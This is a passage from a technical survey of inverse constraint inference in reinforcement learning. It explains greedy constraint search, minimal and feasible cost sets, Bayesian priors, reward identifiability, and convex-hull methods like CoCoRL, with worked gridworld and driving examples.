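5. Stop when the next ban would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

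This search is *greedy*, meaning that it takes the best next step without looking further ahead. Scobee and Sastry prove that its first two bans remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair would, and that this guarantee never falls below about 63%, however many bans it adds. The theorem does not establish whether the bans are true.

The three-by-three room shows how the greedy search differs from the grid method. One person crossed the room through the top middle square. Suppose for simplicity that the only routes are straight through the centre, over the top and under the bottom. If reward is minus the route's length, the exponential model gives them probabilities of 53%, 23% and 23%. The greedy search first bans the centre, which is also guaranteed unsafe under the grid method. The top and bottom routes then have a probability of 50% each. Banning the bottom middle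 square would raise the probability of the observed journey from 50% to 100%, so the search bans that square too. The grid method correctly left that square undetermined, because a person free to take either route would have gone over the top half the time.

The threshold allows this because it applies to the gain per demonstration. Scobee and Sastry measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of journeys is from the observed one. Whatever the number of demonstrations, adding a ban reduces the divergence by exactly −ln(1 − q), where q is the share of journeys predicted to enter the region without the ban. They mostly use a threshold of 0.1, so the search adds a ban if q is more than about 9.5%.

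A fixed cut-off of this kind does not adjust for the strength of the evidence. If 10% of journeys would enter a region when allowed to, but none of the demonstrations do, the search marks the region as forbidden after 10 demonstrations, even though there is a 35% chance that 10 unrestricted journeys would all miss it. It gives the same result after 100 demonstrations, when that chance is about 0.003%. If only 5% of journeys would enter a forbidden region when allowed to, the search fails to mark it even after 1,000 demonstrations, although that many unrestricted journeys would almost certainly have entered it at least once.

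Scobee and Sastry's tests fit this arithmetic. On a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the search found forbidden places, a forbidden action and a forbidden feature. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because someone heading for the bottom right corner would hardly ever make that move anyway. When they lowered the threshold or used fewer demonstrations, the search added more false bans. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions could match the demonstrations closely even though many of the bans were wrong.

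They also tested the search on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward from recordings of people walking through the space without the obstacle, so they did not have to guess what walkers wanted. The search found an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and marked three cells outside it. A lower threshold would have filled in the missing cells, at the risk of marking more false ones.

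The method also requires every demonstration to obey the constraint. If one walker steps on a corner of the obstacle, the search can no longer ban that corner, even if everyone else avoids it. Chance events cause a related problem, because a careful person may end up in a forbidden place by accident. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, adapt the method to settings where actions have random outcomes. They estimate the demonstrator's tolerance for risk along with the constraint, so an action counts as allowed if its chance of leading to a forbidden state is low enough.

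### The smallest constraint that fits

Many later methods look for the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour. Liu and colleagues describe this as keeping only the state-action pairs that are critical to the explanation. In their drawing, a barrier across the middle explains why the demonstrator took a longer path. Barriers at the top and bottom would have changed the path little, so the minimal constraint excludes them.

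A size penalty can follow the evidence more closely than a fixed threshold per demonstration. Suppose a designer subtracts 3 from the log-likelihood for every forbidden cell. The search then bans an unvisited cell only if −N ln(1 − q) is above 3, which means there is less than a 5% chance that people free to enter the cell would all have missed it. As demonstrations accumulate, the search can detect bans on less popular cells. The designer still has to choose the number 3, though. Any penalty above zero also excludes bans that would not have changed the behaviour.

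Preferring small constraints can rule out the true one. On the five-by-five grid in the previous section, three maps still fitted after four demonstrations. The true map forbade both of the undetermined cells, and the other two forbade one each. A rule that picks the map with the fewest forbidden cells must therefore choose a wrong one. More demonstrations would not correct this, because no choice of start and goal could separate the three maps. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers*, point out more generally that finding the minimum constraint does not guarantee that the demonstrator was obeying it.

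There may still be good reasons to prefer an answer with few constraints. Someone who knows that a building has few locked doors can reasonably favour maps with few locked doors. But that preference rests on knowledge the observer had before seeing anyone walk through the building.

### The feasible cost set

Yue and colleagues set out to describe all the costs that could explain the behaviour instead of picking one. They assume that the demonstrator behaves optimally and that the observer knows the reward and the threshold.

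They imagine the demonstrator deviating once, by taking some action a in state s and then returning to their usual behaviour. The *reward advantage* A(s, a) is the extra total reward that the deviation would bring. The conditions on the cost depend on this advantage:

| Action in a given state | Total expected cost of the deviation |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator uses it | Same as usual |
| The demonstrator does not use it, and it would bring more reward | More than usual |
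| The demonstrator does not use it, and it would bring the same reward or less | No more than usual |

Suppose the driver's usual road takes 22 minutes, the short road would take 15 and a scenic road would take 30, and she cares only about time. Her behaviour shows that some constraint must apply to the short road, because otherwise she would take it. It doesn't show whether the scenic road is forbidden, because she would avoid it anyway. A hard constraint that forbade both roads would therefore still leave her behaviour optimal. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their proof, but exclude it by defining the feasible set to be minimal, with constraints only where the behaviour requires them.

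The feasible cost set is therefore smaller than the full identified set and can leave out the true constraint. This happened in two of the four grid worlds tested, where the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones because the true constraints that were missed had no effect on the demonstrator's best behaviour.

The convention is easiest to see when two roads tie. Suppose a parallel road also takes 22 minutes, and the driver never uses it. On a conference poster, Yue and colleagues compare the demonstrator's path with alternatives and write that if an alternative earns the same reward or less, the constraints "may or may not be violated". This is right, since a perfect optimiser can pick either road and stick to it. The minimality condition goes further and assigns the parallel road no higher cost than the usual one. Under the exponential model, however, a driver with only these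 two roads available would take each half the time. Her chance of taking the same given road 20 mornings in a row would be about one in a million, so if she chooses as the model predicts, the same journeys imply that the parallel road is almost certainly forbidden.

Yue and colleagues also give a formula for the costs in the set:

c(s, a) = ζ(s, a) A(s, a) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

V(s) is the total cost that the demonstrator expects from state s onwards, s′ is the next state, and ζ is a nonnegative weight that is positive wherever A is positive. The ζ term puts a cost on actions that would have done better than the demonstrator's own. The V terms change only when a journey incurs its costs, because they cancel from one step to the next and leave only the value at the start. They therefore add the same amount to the total cost of every policy.

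For a hard constraint, the formula reduces to c = ζA, because a demonstrator who is safe from every state has V = 0 everywhere. ζ is set to 0 for actions that would have been worse. The short road would save the driver seven minutes, so its cost is 7ζ, which can be any positive number. Any positive cost bans the road, because the threshold is zero. The set therefore contains infinitely many cost functions, but they all forbid exactly the actions that would have improved on the demonstrator's behaviour.

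Yue and colleagues apply the same conditions to soft constraints when the demonstrator never randomises. In this setting, the conditions accept some costs that do not explain the behaviour, because they check one action at a time. Suppose a person always chooses an action with reward 1 and cost 1, and the average cost per choice may not exceed 1. The alternatives are a bold action with reward 3 and cost 2, and a cautious action with reward 0 and cost 0. Both satisfy the conditions, because the bold action has a higher reward but also a higher cost, and the cautious action has a lower cost but also a lower reward. But tossing a coin to choose between them would give an average reward of 1.5 at an average cost of 1, so a person optimising under this constraint would not always choose the action with reward 1.

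### What more samples can achieve

In practice, the observer has to estimate the demonstrator's policy and how the environment works from samples. Yue and colleagues ask how many samples it takes for the estimated set of costs to come close to the exact one. The two sets are close when every cost in each has a near match in the other. The estimated set then includes a cost near the true one and excludes costs far from everything in the exact set.

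Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for an observer who samples every state and action equally often. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is at most

constant × (number of states × number of actions) / ((1 − γ)⁶ × error²).

Halving the error multiplies this bound by four. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.95, which means looking further ahead, multiplies it by roughly 64. The constant also grows as the smallest non-zero reward advantage shrinks. If a forbidden shortcut would save only a few seconds, the observer needs very accurate estimates to tell that it would save any time.

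These are upper bounds, so a clever observer may need far fewer samples. One of the strategies Yue and colleagues propose concentrates on policies that could still be optimal. It needed the fewest samples of the six strategies they compared in grid worlds. But no sampling strategy shrinks the exact set. As the error goes to zero, the estimated set approaches the exact one, which can still contain many different costs.

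The observer can use fewer samples by learning a correction to the reward instead of a separate constraint. Yue, Wang and colleagues find that this lowers the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9. But the correction may fail to keep people safe where the rewards are different, as the two travellers in the first section illustrated.

### Soft constraints have no natural units

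Some of the ambiguity in a cost function is harmless. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* uses the example of a rule to spend no more than 3 units of energy on average. If we double the cost of every action and raise the threshold to 6, the rule allows exactly the same behaviour. In the two-action model, a cost of 1 on action 2 with a threshold of 0.75 is the same rule as a cost of 4 with a threshold of 3. We can't tell from behaviour which pair of numbers is the "real" one, so the method fixes the threshold in advance and learns only the cost.

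Adding a constant to every step's cost has a similar effect. If the cost of every step rises by 1 and γ is 0.9, the total discounted cost of every endless journey rises by 10, so raising the threshold by 10 leaves the same policies allowed. A learned cost of 0.4 at some junction therefore means little apart from its effect on which policies stay within the threshold.

Fixing the threshold settles the scale of the cost but not which policies are allowed. To settle that, the soft-constraint method alternates between two steps. It finds the best policy under the current cost function and adds it to a collection. Then it changes the cost function to raise the lowest cost among the collected policies as far as possible, while keeping the demonstrator's own behaviour within the threshold. In the long run, all behaviour except the demonstrator's exceeds the threshold. Minimality has the opposite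 effect, because it adds costs only where the demonstrator's behaviour requires them.

The accompanying theorem guarantees that the method ends with a policy that produces the same trajectories as the demonstrator, if only one policy earns the demonstrator's reward. It does not guarantee that the learned cost is the true one. The version used in the experiments replaces the hardest calculation with a simpler one and so loses the guarantee, although this version still converged.

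### What a prior adds

A Bayesian observer reports probabilities instead of a single constraint. They begin with a *prior*, which gives each possible constraint a probability before any demonstrations, and update it to a *posterior*:

posterior(C) ∝ prior(C) × probability of the demonstrations given C.

This is useful when data are limited, because the posterior shows how unlikely the evidence makes each constraint. As demonstrations accumulate, constraints outside the identified set lose almost all their probability. Inside the set, every constraint gives the demonstrations the same probability, so the relative odds of any two stay as they were in the prior, however much data arrives.

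The cap on action 2 shows how much this can matter. With an observed share of 0.88 and a known gap of 2, the cap could be anything from 0.88 to 1. Suppose one observer starts by treating all caps from 0 to 1 as equally likely, while another gives a probability of one half to there being no rule and spreads the other half evenly over all caps. Both have unlimited data and agree about how the person chooses, so they differ only in their priors. The first observer gives a 42% probability that a plan to choose action 2 in 95% of choices is allowed, and the second gives 94%.

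An even prior is not neutral either. If all 33.6 million maps of a five-by-five grid are equally likely, each cell has a one-half probability of being forbidden, so the observer expects about half the room to be off limits before seeing anyone cross it. If the data have no bearing on a cell, its probability stays at one half. Scobee and Sastry also assume equal probabilities, and *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adopts the assumption from them.

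Under an even prior, each of the three maps that remained on that grid has a probability of one third. If the observer instead thinks that each cell independently has a 10% chance of being forbidden, each map with one extra forbidden cell is nine times as likely as the map with both. The map with both, which is the true one, then has a probability of 1 in 19, and further demonstrations would not change that.

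Liu and colleagues describe several ways to implement the Bayesian approach. One method repeatedly proposes a set of forbidden states and a penalty for entering them, checks how well each proposal explains the demonstrations, and can then report either the most probable set or an average over the proposals. This search is impractical when states vary continuously, so a related method trains a neural network to approximate the posterior. Confidence-aware methods use a similar distribution to choose a constraint strict enough for a stated level of confidence. In all of these methods, a point estimate taken from the posterior depends on the prior wherever the data don't determine the constraint.

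Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, also change the data by asking for a ranking of groups of demonstrations, which can include demonstrations that break the constraint to different degrees. A ranking can distinguish constraints that a record of good behaviour alone cannot, so here the posterior can narrow because of the data rather than the prior.

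### The rules in current methods

Researchers still usually prefer small constraints. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, from 2026, describes the aim of the field as finding the minimal set of constraints that makes the demonstrations most likely. In continuous spaces, researchers cannot count forbidden cells, so they use a substitute for size. As Liu and colleagues explain, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trains a neural network to score each state and action between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be allowed, and adds a penalty for low scores. Zhao and colleagues object that the result is highly sensitive to the weight of this penalty, and that the penalty cannot guarantee a unique answer. Two teams can therefore learn different constraints from the same demonstrations if they choose different weights.

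How a method combines scores also matters. In this approach, a route's score is the product of its steps' scores, so a route of ten steps that each score 0.9 gets only about 0.35. According to the 2026 paper, a single unfamiliar step can make a whole route look unsafe, which leads to overcautious behaviour, but a high reward can also lead the learner to choose a route whose safety is very uncertain.

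The method in that paper estimates how closely a state resembles those the demonstrators visited, and limits the value it assigns to actions in unfamiliar states by comparing them with the nearest demonstrated ones. It is not designed to recover the constraint, but it too relies on a rule for choosing among explanations that fit, since it treats distance from the demonstrations as a sign of danger. The rule is sensible if demonstrators kept well away from danger, but it can mislead if they avoided a place only because they had no reason to go there.

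Zhao and colleagues return several constraints instead of one. After finding a constraint that reproduces the demonstrations, their method searches for others that also reproduce them but score the same states and actions differently. Most earlier methods had to train a new policy under each candidate to check it, which takes a long time. Zhao and colleagues instead use a diffusion model, a generative model that turns random noise into realistic examples, to produce trajectories under the candidate constraint and compare them with the demonstrations. People who know the setting can then choose among the constraints.

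The search is still biased toward constraints that forbid little, and a varied collection is only part of the identified set. A place that every constraint in the collection allows may still be undetermined, because the search may have missed a constraint that forbids it. The grid method in the previous section avoided this problem by testing, for each unvisited cell, whether any map that fits the data allows it. That test is much harder when a neural network represents the constraint.

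## What remains when the goal is unknown too?

Most of the methods so far require the observer to know the demonstrator's goal, which real observers rarely do. Without that knowledge, the observer can still infer that visited places are safe under a hard constraint, but can no longer infer from a detour that a constraint blocked the direct route, because the demonstrator may have preferred the detour.

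Observed behaviour does not determine the goal even when there are no constraints. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) describes the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. This set contains infinitely many rewards, however many demonstrations the observer collects. It always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. A binding constraint makes the set even larger.

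### Rewards that fit when the constraints are known

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out exactly which rewards fit when the observer knows the constraints. They describe behaviour by its *occupancy measure* μ(s, a), the share of time, discounted by γ, that the demonstrator spends in state s taking action a. The average reward is then a weighted sum of the rewards r(s, a) with weights μ(s, a), and the average cost is a weighted sum of the costs. The demonstrator chooses the μ that maximises

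Σ r(s, a) μ(s, a) − f(μ)

among those that the dynamics and the constraints allow. The term f is a *regulariser*, which makes some patterns of behaviour less attractive whatever they earn. If f is minus the entropy of the choices, the demonstrator follows the exponential model. If f is zero, the demonstrator is a perfect optimiser.

Under the exponential model, the rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal are exactly those of the form

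r(s, a) = ∇f(μ)(s, a) + [η(s) − γ E η(s′)] + Σ λᵢ cᵢ(s, a), with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where the last sum includes only the binding constraints.

The gradient ∇f(μ) contains what the observer learns from how often the demonstrator takes each action. Under the exponential model, it is the logarithm of the choice probability. If the demonstrator takes one action three times as often as another in the same state, the gradient term for the first action is ln 3, or 1.10, higher.

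The bracket is called *potential shaping*. It assigns an arbitrary number η(s) to each state, adds η(s) to the reward for leaving state s, and subtracts the discounted number for the next state. Each state's number is therefore subtracted on the way in and added back on the way out. Like the V terms in the cost formula of Yue and colleagues, these numbers cancel over a whole journey except at the start, so shaping favours no policy over another.

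The remaining term exists only because of the constraints. For each binding constraint, the observer can add any positive multiple of its cost to the reward without changing the behaviour. A driver who already uses a noisy street as often as a rule allows would not use it more often if she liked it twice as much. These additions form a *cone*, which extends without limit in certain directions but not in the opposite ones. In the two-action example, the cone is the arm of the L where the gap is at least 1.10. A slack constraint adds nothing to the set.

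With other regularisers, the set can grow even when no rule applies. Suppose f is half the sum of the squared shares of the two actions. A person whose gap is g then chooses action 2 with a share of (g + 1)/2, up to a maximum of 1. Anyone with a gap of 1 or more always chooses action 2, so the observer can't distinguish a gap of 2 from a gap of 20. In general, if the demonstrator never takes some action, the observer can lower that action's reward indefinitely and still explain the behaviour. Earlier work had shown that, without constraints, observers can recover a reward up to potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this result depends on the entropy regulariser, which gives every action a positive probability.

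### When a learned reward carries over

Potential shaping makes no difference in the environment where the observer learned the reward, but it can mislead in a new one. Suppose a driver can turn left towards a bridge or right towards a tunnel, gets home one step later either way, and doesn't care which she uses. Her true reward is zero everywhere. Let γ be 0.9, and let η be 10 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward is then −9 for turning left and 10 at the bridge. The 10 comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9, and both routes still have a total of zero.

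Now suppose that, because of roadworks, every driver who turns left ends up in the tunnel. Under the shaped reward, turning left gives −9, with nothing later to offset it, so a planner would accept considerable inconvenience to avoid turning left, although the driver would not mind it. A smaller change causes a smaller error. If only 1% of drivers who turn left end up in the tunnel, turning left is worth −9 + 0.99 × 9, or −0.09.

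For entropy and similar regularisers, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove what it takes for every reward that fits the demonstrations to produce the right behaviour under any small change in the dynamics and any cost thresholds. It requires all those rewards to equal the true one up to a single constant added to every state and action. The constant does not affect behaviour because every policy collects it equally. Rewards that differ from the true one by shaping fail when the dynamics change, as in the roadworks example, and those that differ by a term from the cone fail when someone relaxes or removes a constraint.

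If the environment has more than one state and any reward is possible, no amount of behaviour in a single environment meets this requirement. The observer therefore needs to restrict the possible rewards. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = Φw, where Φ lists the features of every state and action and the weights w are unknown. Write Ψ for the matrix of constraint costs, P for the dynamics, and E for the matrix that matches each state and action with its state, so that the columns of E − γP generate all the potential shapings. The observer can recover the reward exactly if

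rank [Φ, E − γP, Ψ] = rank Φ + rank [E − γP, Ψ].

The condition means that no non-zero combination of the features is a shaping, a combination of costs, or a mixture of the two. When it holds, any two different rewards in the class differ in a way that affects behaviour. An observer who knows the dynamics and the costs can check the condition without any demonstrations. No feature can satisfy it in the two-action example, because shaping can raise both rewards together and the cost can raise one of them alone, so combining the two can produce every possible reward.

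Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid of 36 cells, with reward in two of them. Moves went as intended 90% of the time, and the demonstrator could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two restricted areas. They compared two reward classes, one with a weight for each of the 20 cells along the edge and one with a weight for every cell. Only the edge class satisfies the rank condition, because the larger class can assign reward to a restricted area directly and so reproduce the penalty for entering it. They also tried learning a reward as if there were no constraints. The table shows how far the resulting behaviour fell short of the best possible under the true reward, counting entropy.

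| Reward class | Constraints during learning | Shortfall, same constraints | Shortfall, constraints lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 edge cells | Included | below 10⁻⁹ | below 10⁻⁹ |
| All 36 cells | Included | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.0017 |
| 20 edge cells | Ignored | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| All 36 cells | Ignored | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The learner that ignored the constraints and could give every cell its own reward did well under the original constraints but worst of all without them. With so many weights, it could account for the demonstrator's avoidance of the restricted areas by giving them low rewards, which stayed low after the restriction was removed. The learner that included the constraints and could also give each of the 36 cells its own reward lost very little. The theorem does not guarantee this small loss, because the algorithm could have picked other rewards in the same class that would have done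 much worse.

These results use the demonstrator's exact behaviour. In a second test, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used between 10 and 10,000 recorded journeys. With more journeys, the learner that included the constraints got closer to the demonstrator's policy, while the learner that ignored them stayed far from it. Both learners recovered the reward better under a limit on the weights that favours having few non-zero ones. The true reward is zero in all but two cells, so the limit probably helped because it matched the truth, as the preference for small constraints did.

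### How far a penalty can replace a constraint

Fitting a reward while ignoring the constraints in effect treats them as penalties. This can work perfectly on a single task. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the regulariser is strictly convex, as entropy is, a constrained demonstrator behaves exactly like an unconstrained one whose reward is r − λc, where λ is the multiplier from the optimality conditions.

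But λ depends on the goal, so a penalty that is exactly right for one goal is too weak for a stronger desire and too strict for a weaker one. In the two-action model with a cap of 0.75, a person whose gap exceeds 1.10 behaves as if there were a penalty equal to the gap minus 1.10. An observer would therefore learn a penalty of 0.90 from a person with a gap of 2. If the observer applied that penalty to someone with a gap of 3, the net gap would be 2.10 and this person would choose action 2 in 89% of choices, well above the cap. For someone with a gap of 0.5, the same penalty would reduce the share of action 2 from 62% to 40%, although the cap allows 62%.

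*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that for perfect optimisers a penalty can fail even on the original task. In its example, neither of two actions may make up more than half of all choices, so the only permitted policy is to toss a fair coin. An observer who ignores the rule must conclude that the two actions have equal rewards, since otherwise the demonstrator would always choose the better one. But then always choosing action 1 is just as good as tossing the coin, and it breaks the rule. Rewarding entropy as well prevents this, because with equal rewards the coin toss becomes the only best policy.

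Their other negative result also applies to demonstrators who follow the exponential model. Suppose a demonstrator under the same rule faces two tasks. In the first, both actions earn 1. In the second, action 1 earns 0 and action 2 earns 1. The demonstrator tosses a coin in both because the rule requires it. A penalty can explain the coin toss in the first task only if it is the same for both actions, and in the second only if it is larger by 1 for action 2. No single penalty can explain both, even if the observer knows the rewards in each task, although the constraint is the same in both.

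For a single task with a known reward, though, learning a penalty may be simpler. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) starts from the usual approach, which has three nested steps. The computer finds the best policy for a given cost and multiplier, adjusts the multiplier until the policy obeys the constraint, and adjusts the cost until the policy resembles the demonstrator's. Only the product of the multiplier and the cost affects the policy. If the class of candidate costs contains every non-negative multiple of each cost in it, the computer can leave out the multiplier and learn the product directly. The problem then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with the computer keeping the known reward fixed and learning a correction to it.

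The simpler method matched or outperformed earlier ones on simulated robot-control tasks. The theorem does not cover classifiers that label each action 0 or 1, because doubling a cost of 1 gives 2, which these classifiers cannot output. Allowing costs of any size also gives up a condition that some earlier performance guarantees needed, although Hugessen and colleagues point out that large neural networks often fail to meet the conditions for those guarantees anyway.

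This result is compatible with Lindner and colleagues' example of two tasks. The learned correction includes the multiplier for the task it was learned on, so it may be wrong for another task, just as the penalty of 0.90 was. Yue and colleagues find that transferring the constraint instead of the correction makes unsafe behaviour in a new environment less likely.

### Mixtures of safe behaviour

Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), assumes that the demonstrators may have had different goals but obeyed the same constraints. It does not try to infer those goals. Each policy has a list of accumulated features, such as the expected time spent speeding or driving close to another car. The constraints limit weighted sums of these features, but the observer does not know the weights, the thresholds or how many constraints there are.

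Suppose the features are the average minutes per trip that a delivery driver spends in two residential districts, north and south. Three drivers who obey the rules average (2, 2), (2, 6) and (6, 2). Any constraint has the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≤ b, and it must allow all three drivers. In particular,

2w₁ + 6w₂ ≤ b and 6w₁ + 2w₂ ≤ b.

Adding these and halving the result gives 4w₁ + 4w₂ ≤ b. An average of (4, 4) is therefore guaranteed safe, although no driver had it. A new driver could achieve it by following one colleague's habits on half the days and the other's on the rest.

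The same reasoning works for any mixture. The safe policies form a *convex* set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also safe. The whole triangle with the three drivers at its corners is therefore safe. This triangle is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations. To find a plan for a new goal, CoCoRL turns the sides of the hull into constraints and gives them to a standard planner.

The observations don't determine whether an average of (5, 5), which lies outside the triangle, is allowed. One possible rule requires at least 2 minutes in each district and allows at most 8 in total, which forbids (5, 5). Another requires between 2 and 6 minutes in each district, which permits it. Suppose one driver wants to spend as little time as possible in both districts, another likes the south and dislikes the north, and the third has the opposite tastes. Under either rule, they would choose exactly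 the averages that the observer saw. More trips by the same three drivers with the same goals would not distinguish the rules. Trips by a driver who likes both districts equally would, because that driver would reach (6, 6) under the second rule but could not exceed a total of 8 minutes under the first.

Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest set of plans that can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. The true constraints might coincide exactly with the sides of the hull. All the demonstrators would then have obeyed them, and each demonstration would be optimal for some goal, even if only because the demonstrator was indifferent. So any plan outside the hull breaks at least one set of constraints that fits the data.

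When a constraint limits a total, an observer can't establish that a plan is safe by checking its steps one at a time. Suppose two drivers pass through the same square. One takes a noisy street before it and a quiet street after it, and the other does the reverse. If a soft constraint allows an average of one noisy street per trip, both drivers obey it, and so does anyone who follows one driver's whole route on some days and the other's on the rest. But someone who combines the noisy half of each route uses two noisy streets on every trip, which breaks the constraint. The combined route would be safe under a hard constraint on individual streets, because every street on it has been part of a permitted journey.

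If the observer knows nothing about the demonstrators' goals, they cannot guarantee that anything is unsafe, because people who are indifferent between all options may never choose some permitted ones. Lindner and colleagues recover part of the unsafe region by assuming that each demonstrator optimises some unknown weighted sum of the features and is not indifferent between all the demonstrated policies. The driver at (2, 6) must then like (2, 6) at least as much as (2, 2) and (6, 2), so an extra minute in the south is never a disadvantage to this driver and is worth at least as much as an extra minute in the north.

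Compared with (2, 6), an average of (1, 8) gives up one minute in the north for two more in the south. This driver would definitely have preferred it, so if a plan with that average exists, it must be forbidden. The same argument does not apply to (5, 5), which gives up one minute in the south for three more in the north, so whether it is forbidden remains undetermined even under the stronger assumptions. The observer can therefore infer constraints from forgone paths without knowing the exact goal, but only for alternatives that every possible goal would rank higher.

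### When the hull fills the safe set

The safety guarantee requires only that the demonstrations obey the constraints, even if the demonstrators perform their tasks badly. But a small hull may exclude the best safe plan. Lindner and colleagues show that the resulting loss eventually disappears if the demonstrators are optimal, their goals are weighted sums of the features, and the goals of new tasks come from the same distribution.

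With these assumptions, each goal normally leads to a corner of the true safe set. As more people demonstrate, the hull gains the corners that matter for likely goals. If the safe set has at most N corners, the chance of losing any reward on a new task is no more than δ after

log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N)

demonstrations. For 10 corners and a 10% chance of loss, this is 459. The number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features. In simple tests with a single state, the learner did need more demonstrations when there were more features, but the number of true constraints made little difference.

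The hull may never include corners of the safe set that no likely goal leads to. In the delivery example, if every driver likes one district and dislikes the other, nobody will demonstrate (6, 6) even when it is allowed. This does no harm as long as future drivers have similar tastes. The hull therefore converges to the part of the safe set that the expected tasks require, which can be smaller than the whole set. Having demonstrators with a variety of goals partly makes up for not knowing what any one of them wanted.

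Lindner and colleagues also prove convergence for demonstrators who choose better policies with exponentially higher probability, but the bound on the number of demonstrations is far too large to be useful. With four features, γ = 0.9 and moderate randomness (β = 1), it is about 10¹⁸ for the same 10 corners. The proof also gives each corner a fixed positive probability, which makes sense if people choose among a finite number of policies. If policies vary continuously, demonstrations may get closer and closer to a corner without reaching it, so the loss would shrink towards zero but might never be exactly zero.

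In practice, the observer has to estimate each demonstrator's averages from a limited number of trips, so the corners of the hull may be slightly wrong. A cautious observer can put a confidence region around each corner and keep only the plans that lie inside every hull whose corners fall within these regions. The guarantee then holds with high probability, but if there are few trips, there may be no plans left.

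### Tests on a grid and at a crossroads

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three ways of learning rewards or penalties. One learned a separate reward for each demonstrator and added their average to the new task's reward. Another learned individual rewards together with a shared penalty. The third was given every demonstrator's true reward and learned only the shared penalty. They also included an idealised imitator, which stored the demonstrators' exact policies and used whichever one scored best on the new task.

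The experiments used 100 randomly generated worlds of 10 by 10 cells, with 20 goal cells and limits on how often the demonstrators could enter 10 others. CoCoRL always produced safe policies, and these approached the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the three reward-learning methods was reliably safe, including the one given the true rewards. The imitator did exactly as well as CoCoRL until the dynamics changed. The demonstrators had made a random move 20% of the time, and in a new world without this randomness, the imitator's policies broke the constraints because the same policy accumulates different features when the dynamics change. CoCoRL stayed safe by finding a new policy whose features still lay inside the hull.

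The other test used a simulated car at a four-way junction. The demonstrators were simulated drivers with different destinations and different preferences about speed and steering. The constraints allowed speeding and driving too close to another car in at most 20% of steps each, leaving the road in at most 10%, and collisions in at most 5%. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL learned to drive well and safely. With fewer, the planner sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car waited at the junction, which is safe but gets no reward. Every policy the planner found inside the hull obeyed the true constraints.

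Crashes also lowered the penalty-based drivers' reward, and the drivers usually avoided them, but they ignored the speed and distance limits that conflicted with their goals. They broke the constraints much more often when the researchers reused the learned penalty with a new goal. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the penalty was no longer the right size, as the two-action model would predict.

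In one test, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and CoCoRL then had to drive straight on. It did so safely, which the imitator could not do at all. But this success depended on giving the learner only the four features that describe unsafe events, which the researchers did to keep the problem simple. If "went straight on" had also been a feature, it would have been zero in every demonstration, and the hull would have ruled out going straight. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that with the full list of features, the learner would need more varied demonstrations to discover that the additional features are harmless. An observer who leaves a feature out assumes that no constraint depends on it, and the demonstrations can't confirm that assumption.

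### Demonstrators with different preferences

Researchers have also begun to learn how demonstrators differ. When demonstrators are imperfect, the set of possible goals usually grows. If a driver who always chooses the best road takes one of two roads every time, the other cannot be better, but if the driver may fall short of the best by up to one unit of reward, the other road may be better by that much. Lazzati and colleagues define a feasible reward set for a demonstrator whose shortfall lies in a known range, but prove that no algorithm can learn such sets efficiently when there are very many states. They instead score each candidate reward by how close the demonstrator comes to the best performance under it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) builds feasible reward sets from several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal.

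Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to recover preferences and constraints together in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. Their method, MOCI, takes a mixed collection of journeys that aren't labelled by who made them. It repeatedly estimates the probability that each journey belongs to each type of person, adjusts the reward weights for each type, and adds hard constraints that make the whole collection more probable.

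In one test, the researchers mixed 10 journeys by simulated walkers who preferred grass with 10 by walkers who preferred rocks. None of the walkers could enter the water. MOCI identified both preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary tiles that nobody had visited. It makes the same kind of mistake as Scobee and Sastry's method because it adds constraints with the same kind of greedy search and fixed threshold. Including walkers with different goals does not prevent this mistake if none of those goals leads them to the tile.

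On a five-by-five grid, Shah and colleagues report an average squared error of 0.027 for the constraints MOCI inferred, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Most of this improvement must come from something other than modelling separate preferences. In another experiment, with 50 random sets of journeys, a version of MOCI that assumed everyone had the same preferences had an error of 0.0267, against 0.0233 for the version with two types, and this difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Modelling two types of walker did make the journeys slightly more probable, but the user has to choose the number of types in advance.

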